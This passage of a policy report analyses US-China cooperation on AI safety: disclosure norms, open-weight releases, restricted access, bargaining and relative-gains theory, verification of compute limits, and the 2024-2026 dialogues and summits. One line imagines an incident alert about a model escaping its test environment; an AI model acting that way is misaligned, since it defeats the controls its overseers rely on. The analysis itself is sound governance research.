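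Each company had reasons to publish on its own, since the first to publish a historic result would win the credit and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint statement reduced that temptation, because each could see what the other would say and neither lost credit by staying quiet about the details. They had also worked together in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's public models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

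This was an easier case than most. An attack on a cipher either works or doesn't, so the two companies had little room to disagree about the danger. A remedy was available, as CFC substitutes were in the ozone case. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that both companies recommended switching to it faster. Neither had to give up a product. The US government was closely involved, so its advice may explain their identical conduct better than any norm between them.

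It would also be hard to extend this norm to rival countries. The statement mentions only the American government. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. If every developer told its own government first, they would all follow the same practice, but each government could use what it learned to spy on the others before warning anyone. A disclosure norm that protected everyone would have to specify when other governments are told about a flaw.

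### Open models, chosen customers and outsiders

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't watch how people use it, remove a dangerous ability later or recall the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Staged access ends at release, so the developer has to take all its precautions beforehand. For example, before OpenAI released its open models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might make of it. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "high" risk level.

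A norm against openly releasing the most capable models would affect some countries more than others. Chinese developers and poorer countries rely on openness, so they might see such a norm as a way to protect American companies. But this conflict may be shrinking. MacCarthy reports that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed, partly because it fears that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks.

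MacCarthy suggests that cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face host a foreign open model only if it has passed safety tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. This uses market access as leverage without asking China to sign anything. It would slow ordinary businesses more than determined criminals, who could still copy a model from an unregulated site. Reaching businesses would still matter, since by an estimate MacCarthy cites, Chinese open models have more than a third of corporate use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

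Restricted access raises the question of who chooses the users. A developer that gives a hacking tool only to trusted defenders is following a safety norm, but if a government approves the list, the same practice can reward allies and leave other countries exposed. A Brazilian bank denied access, for example, would have less help than an American bank in finding the same software flaws. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, but MacCarthy argues that the United States has created a de facto licensing regime by using export controls to decide which models go to the public, which go only to approved users and which go to nobody.

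Published criteria for choosing early users would make the norm easier for other countries to accept. Washington has so far kept its framework secret, even within the United States. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller American developers were unhappy with the framework. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left out open-source developers when previewing it.

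Some norms are still worth following when a competitor ignores them. An incident report helps other companies fix a fault whether or not everyone files one, and moving to safer cryptography protects a bank against every attacker. Restricting access depends much more on competitors doing the same, because without them it only delays the spread of a capability. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Finke assumes, limiting access to an American model's hacking abilities gives defenders about seven months before someone else may release the same abilities freely. That could be enough time to repair the most important software.

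### Do norms lead to treaties?

So far AI norms have led to domestic law more often than to treaties. Several companies had safety frameworks before anyone required them, the Seoul commitments made the practice an international expectation, and the EU and California then gave it legal force. California may go further. In September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered recommendations on compulsory outside checks and on ways to shut models down. In November the state set out its next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance worldwide.

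Norms can also achieve much of what a treaty would. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, yet for more than 25 years after 1998 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. Governments kept to the norm partly because they had built a worldwide monitoring network that could detect violations. No comparable system can detect an AI model that a company trained in secret or tested badly.

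There is also evidence that norms are used to justify not having laws. When Trump announced the September accord, he said that AI companies should police themselves, and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. A Justice Department task force is also challenging California's AI laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers a self-regulation standard a welcome result in many ways. By contrast, Team Human, a new public movement described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

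The accord leaves open whether its measures will become law, since its signatories accept that this may eventually make sense. Legislators and foreign governments will have a tested procedure to copy if the auditors publish their findings. But if the auditors report only to the boards that hired them, a government can cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, and nobody will be able to show that the accord failed.

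Even if every developer followed the norms, a gap between countries would remain, because the companies' duties are to their own governments, customers and shareholders. None of the texts in the table obliges the United States or China to warn the other about a dangerous model, and no company can make that promise for either government.

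## Is disagreement the main obstacle, or are rivalry and mistrust?

Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed on how dangerous AI is, they could still fail to limit it. They might disagree about whose companies should give up more, or each might suspect the other of carrying on in secret. People who put power and verification first think this rivalry and mistrust are the main obstacle. In their view, the two governments already share enough fear to cooperate, and more talk about stakes and values won't help. Their critics reply that governments would find ways around rivalry and cheating if they were frightened enough. The two countries' talks on AI since 2024 offer some support to each side.

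### Choosing a deal and keeping it

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves two problems. States have to bargain over which of several deals to accept and enforce the one they choose.

Agreement on the danger solves neither problem. Suppose the United States and China both want to limit the computing power that developers use to train AI. The United States might propose freezing each country at its present level, which would preserve the American lead. China might propose the same ceiling for both. Each government could prefer either limit to a race and still hold out for the one it likes better.

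Fearon's main finding was that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. States that expect many years of benefits have more to lose by cheating, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose one version of a deal is worth 10 a year more to a state than the other, and that holding out for a year loses the state 50 but has an even chance of making its rival give in. If the deal lasts 20 years, the expected gain from holding out is 100, which is more than the 50 lost, so the state waits. If it lasts five years, the expected gain is only 25, so the state accepts the worse terms now. This is an argument for temporary agreements such as the five-year cap that Finke proposes, although a state has less to lose by cheating as the end date approaches.

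Fearon also pointed out that states have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect nobody to enforce. If Washington and Beijing never discuss limits on AI, it may be because they see no way to hold each other to them, though an observer may conclude that they don't care about the danger.

### When a rival gains more

A state may also refuse a deal that benefits it because the deal benefits its rival more. Joseph Grieco (1988) made this argument about relative gains against Keohane and others who he thought had focused too much on cheating. He proposed that a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Here k measures how much the state fears its partner, so it is low between allies and high between enemies.

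For example, suppose a deal gives one state 10 and its rival 14. If k is 1, the deal is worth 6 to the first state, which accepts it. If k is 3, the deal is worth −2 and the state refuses it, even if it is certain that its rival would comply.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which relative gains impede cooperation. Duncan Snidal (1991) showed that they matter most when only two states are involved, because among many states, one that falls behind one partner can still gain on others. Robert Powell (1991) argued that they matter when a state could turn its extra gains into a military threat. Two countries dominate frontier AI and it has military uses, so it meets both conditions, which makes cooperation harder.

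Both governments are giving up profits in the chip trade for this reason. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China may still buy Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American chip available to it under license, but Bessent said Chinese orders were scarce because China wanted to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

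A large enough shared danger would outweigh such concerns. If the deal in the example also prevented a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100, the gains would be 110 and 114, and the first state would value the deal at 98 even if k were 3. But if its government doubted the catastrophe, it would leave out the 100 and value the deal at −2.

### Promises nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and joined it, publicly accepting both the danger and the rule. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

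A government that takes the danger of AI seriously could reasonably remember that case. If it stops and its rival secretly continues, the danger remains and the rival gets ahead. In the earlier race model, even a state that put the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent did best by racing if it was sure the other would race.

Inspections can reduce this fear, but they can also make a state less secure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy plan an attack. If no level of access allows the first without risking the second, states keep arming even though they would both prefer a deal. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations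 weapons inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. The United States made a similar objection in 2001, when it rejected a draft inspection system for the biological weapons treaty partly because visits could expose its defense work and its companies' secrets.

To verify an agreement on AI, inspectors would need access to data centers that may also hold military programs and the weights of a company's best model. A rival would gain far more from copying a model than from seeing a missile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale AI work without revealing everything about it. One would use security features inside the chips, two would attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three would rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Baker's team think states could eventually verify an agreement this way,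 but much of the equipment still needs research.

### A treaty written for rivals

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in 2025 for parties that don't trust each other. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI but lets people keep using existing systems.

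The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments could evade these limits by hiding chips, so the agreement has to work in stages. Governments first locate their AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100s to registered sites. Inspectors can then check what the chips are doing. The draft also bans research that would lead toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, because better methods could let someone train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

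Chips are easier to monitor than research because they are expensive, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large clusters need a lot of electricity. Research needs little more than a few talented people and some computers, so a government would have a good chance of hiding it. Scher and colleagues would use several methods at once to detect it, but they acknowledge that advances in AI could make their plan less effective.

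They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their draft is therefore mixed evidence for the view that verification is what's missing, because it offers a fairly detailed answer to mistrust and governments have not taken it up. If mistrust were the only obstacle, one would expect governments at least to be testing the verification equipment.

### Research that rivals could share

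Concern about relative gains can prevent states from cooperating even on safety research, because methods that make a model safer may also make it more useful. Training from human feedback is the best-known example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it helped turn language models into popular products.

Bucknall and colleagues examined which safety topics rivals could work on together without advancing dangerous capabilities, revealing sensitive information or giving a partner an opportunity to do harm. They found that the most suitable topics were verification methods and shared protocols, such as common procedures for managing risk. Knowing how to prove that a data center is idle doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. Joint tests for dangerous abilities are harder, since a realistic question about building a weapon may contain part of the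 answer.

This kind of sharing has a Cold War precedent. The United States fitted electronic locks to some of its nuclear weapons so that nobody could fire them without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. A lock made a Soviet missile less likely to start a war by accident without making it more destructive.

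Governments have chosen only some of the topics that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. Washington and Beijing say they will exchange views on risks, and Bessent has added practices for testing models, which comes close to a shared protocol. Neither government has publicly included the verification of limits on AI in the agenda.

### Would more fear buy more inspection?

The main reply to the mistrust argument is that verification has drawbacks, and a government's willingness to accept them depends on how much danger it sees. In an example constructed for this report, a state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and a treaty removes the risk if both sides comply. If the rival cheats, the risk remains and the honest state also loses 30 by falling behind. Without inspections, the state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will comply. Inspections raise that to 95 percent, but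 the state loses 4 through exposed secrets and delays.

| Perceived chance of catastrophe | Value of a treaty without inspections | Value of a treaty with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −12.5 | −0.75 |
| 10 percent | −10 | 4 |
| 40 percent | 5 | 32.5 |

A state that puts the danger at 10 percent takes it seriously but would sign a treaty only if it were verified, so mistrust is what stops it from signing an unverified one. A state that puts the danger at 5 percent would refuse either treaty, and better inspections would not change its mind unless they were also cheaper. A state that puts it at 40 percent would sign even without inspections. With these numbers, verification changes the decision only for states whose estimates are between about 6 and 30 percent.

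Deeper rivalry widens that range. If the loss from falling behind is 60 instead of 30, a state signs an unverified treaty only when it puts the danger above 60 percent, but the threshold for a verified treaty rises only from about 6 percent to about 7 percent. Good inspections can therefore offset much of the effect of rivalry, provided the state believes there is at least some minimum level of danger.

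The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections in the 1980s fits both the argument that mistrust is the main obstacle and the argument that disagreement is. After decades of resisting foreign inspectors, it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the United States in 1987. Under the treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants. They still had opposed political systems, so verification made cooperation possible without shared values. But inspection methods had not changed much in the preceding few years, while the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He badly wanted to spend less on the military, and he later wrote that the Chernobyl accident had opened his eyes to what nuclear weapons could do.

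### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first government meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 and reached no agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent a technical team led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. In statements afterward, the United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

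The mismatch could be an accident of planning, but China may have sent diplomats because the restrictions were its main grievance. If so, rivalry explains both the choice of delegates and the result.

Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each already thought it was a good idea. The two governments only negotiated when and where to say so. By Keohane's definition, this is closer to harmony than to cooperation, since neither government had to change its policy. It also explains why the statement needed no inspectors, even though outsiders can't easily check how a country makes its nuclear decisions.

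Official talks resumed only under Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Bessent spoke afterward of a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors", and Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on talks between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Guo spoke more broadly than Bessent, describing the aim as developing and governing AI for the common welfare, and did not mention terrorists or criminals.

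This is the best evidence that perceived danger matters. The rivalry had not eased between early 2024 and May 2026, but a new model, Mythos, had shown the threat AI posed to everyone's computers. However, Mythos also changed the balance of power. Anthropic gave early access to organizations in 15 countries but to none in China, and turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for it. Beijing therefore had reason to talk whether it feared AI attacks in general or America's lead.

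Each side has explained the other's interest in the talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent credited the American lead with bringing China to the table. According to Asia Times, commentators in Chinese state media wrote in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They disagreed about who was ahead, but both assumed that governments were moved by their relative position.

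### One channel, two names

The US and Chinese governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in New York (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They had already met in Geneva two years earlier, so it was the first only within that trade mechanism. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to the ministry. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised almost the opposite approach, with technical experts included and trade disputes kept out, so that neither side could offer safety in exchange for chips.

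On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he expected no new guardrails from his summit with Xi in Washington. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The summit still produced the incident channel and a plan for further talks.

The official accounts describe the same arrangements in slightly different words. The September wording in the table comes from the American and Chinese government texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On the wider relationship, the American wording is from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (May 2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (November 2026).

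| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Date of the next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Basis of the wider relationship | "fairness and reciprocity" | "respect, fairness and reciprocity" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably refer to the same technology. But researchers use the word for something nobody has built yet, so an "SI incident", read literally, would exclude every accident that today's models could cause. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text, published the next day, used only "AI",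 as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Either Beijing had not agreed to the new term, or it had agreed only to let the Americans use it.

The extra "respect" may matter more. In Chinese diplomacy the word usually covers respect for the country's political system and its claim to Taiwan, which Xi raised again in Shenzhen. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar gap in the May texts. Both promised "strategic stability", but the two sides meant different things by it. She called this "a mutually useful ambiguity". It let each leader claim a success without accepting the other's idea of the relationship.

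Ambiguity is less useful in an alarm system. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A duty officer in Beijing who received a message about a model escaping its test environment might have no agreed way to tell whether the message was a request for help, an admission or a bluff.

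When a reporter asked whether the bilateral talks would be enough to govern AI globally, Guo repeated China's preference for the UN (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set modest expectations for the November summit. The Straits Times reported that he told a New York audience the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and the plan included no commitment to slow AI down (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). On 16 November, the day of the new chip restrictions, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, and she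 objected to closed and exclusive groups.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city, Trump opposed any global regulation that could stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He also told NBC that he and Xi favored minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

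Bessent made the claim about military AI a day later, in an interview with the business channel CNBC. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule is broader. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming drones makes a military decision without a human, so it would breach the first rule but probably not the second.

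Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't confirm either version. In it Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", with no mention of weapons or armed forces. The foreign ministry's account describes no agreed safety mechanism, EconoTimes reported, although it says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general principle that Xi has often stated, and he presented it as something the two countries should do. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear point. China's summaries often leave things out, so its silence is not a denial. Until Beijing says more, the only source for the military understanding is the American account.

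The fate of the November dialogue is even less clear. It was still due on 17 November. Xinhua reported that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but it did not mention a session on AI. Bessent discussed military AI, chips and trade in an interview after the summit. By early December there was no clear public sign that the dialogue had produced a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a shared test. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

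### Which explanation fits the record

Most of these events fit more than one explanation, as the table shows.

| Event | Explanations it fits | What makes it hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement in Geneva, May 2024 | Rivalry; different priorities | The delegations were badly matched |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | All of them | Neither side had to change a policy |
| Talks revived in Beijing, May 2026 | Growing fear of AI; rivalry | Mythos revealed a danger and an American lead together |
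| Incident channel, September 2026 | All of them | It demands very little |
| New chip restrictions, November 2026 | Rivalry | US officials also call Chinese models dangerous |
| Trump's opposition to global rules | Doubt about the danger; rivalry; dislike of regulation | He opposes strict rules at home too |
| No public plan to verify limits | Doubt about the danger; fear of exposing secrets | Governments may be discussing it privately |

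The September channel counts against the strong claim that states must agree on the stakes before they can cooperate at all. The US and China set it up even though Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed human control (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). But the channel demands little of either side, so it is little evidence of whether they could agree on a limit while seeing the danger so differently.

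Rivalry best explains the chip restrictions, since a government that cared only about joint gains would sell more chips. In Bessent's case, rivalry is harder to separate from views about the stakes. He argued that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who thinks this way sees China's progress as one of the main dangers of AI, and would expect a treaty that let China catch up to increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

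Mistrust of China cannot by itself explain Trump's attitude to regulation. A president who feared AI but doubted that Beijing would keep its word would probably refuse an international limit, but he might still want binding safety rules for American companies where these would barely reduce the country's lead. Trump prefers self-regulation at home, which suggests he would reject a strict limit even if inspectors could verify it perfectly, either because he thinks the danger is small or because he dislikes regulation. Xi's views are harder to infer from domestic policy, because China's rules on political content don't show how he would respond to a verifiable limit on capabilities.

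The American experts MacCarthy and Schonander argue that US-China talks should not aim at a treaty or even at shared norms. In the "parallel" approach they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, each country describes its own precautions and adopts whatever it finds useful from the other's, without making its conduct depend on what the other does. This avoids bargaining and enforcement, and it may build some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. This would bring back Fearon's problems of bargaining and enforcement, but unlike the parallel approach, it would reveal whether either government is prepared to give something up.

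If a government offered to accept a limit provided the other side accepted inspections, that would be much better evidence of its intentions than another statement about human control. If the other side refused, the government could fairly blame mistrust or rivalry. Joint work on verification would be a less risky way to signal willingness to accept a limit. Bucknall and colleagues found that such work carries relatively little risk of helping a rival, and a government that never intended to accept a limit would have little reason to fund it.
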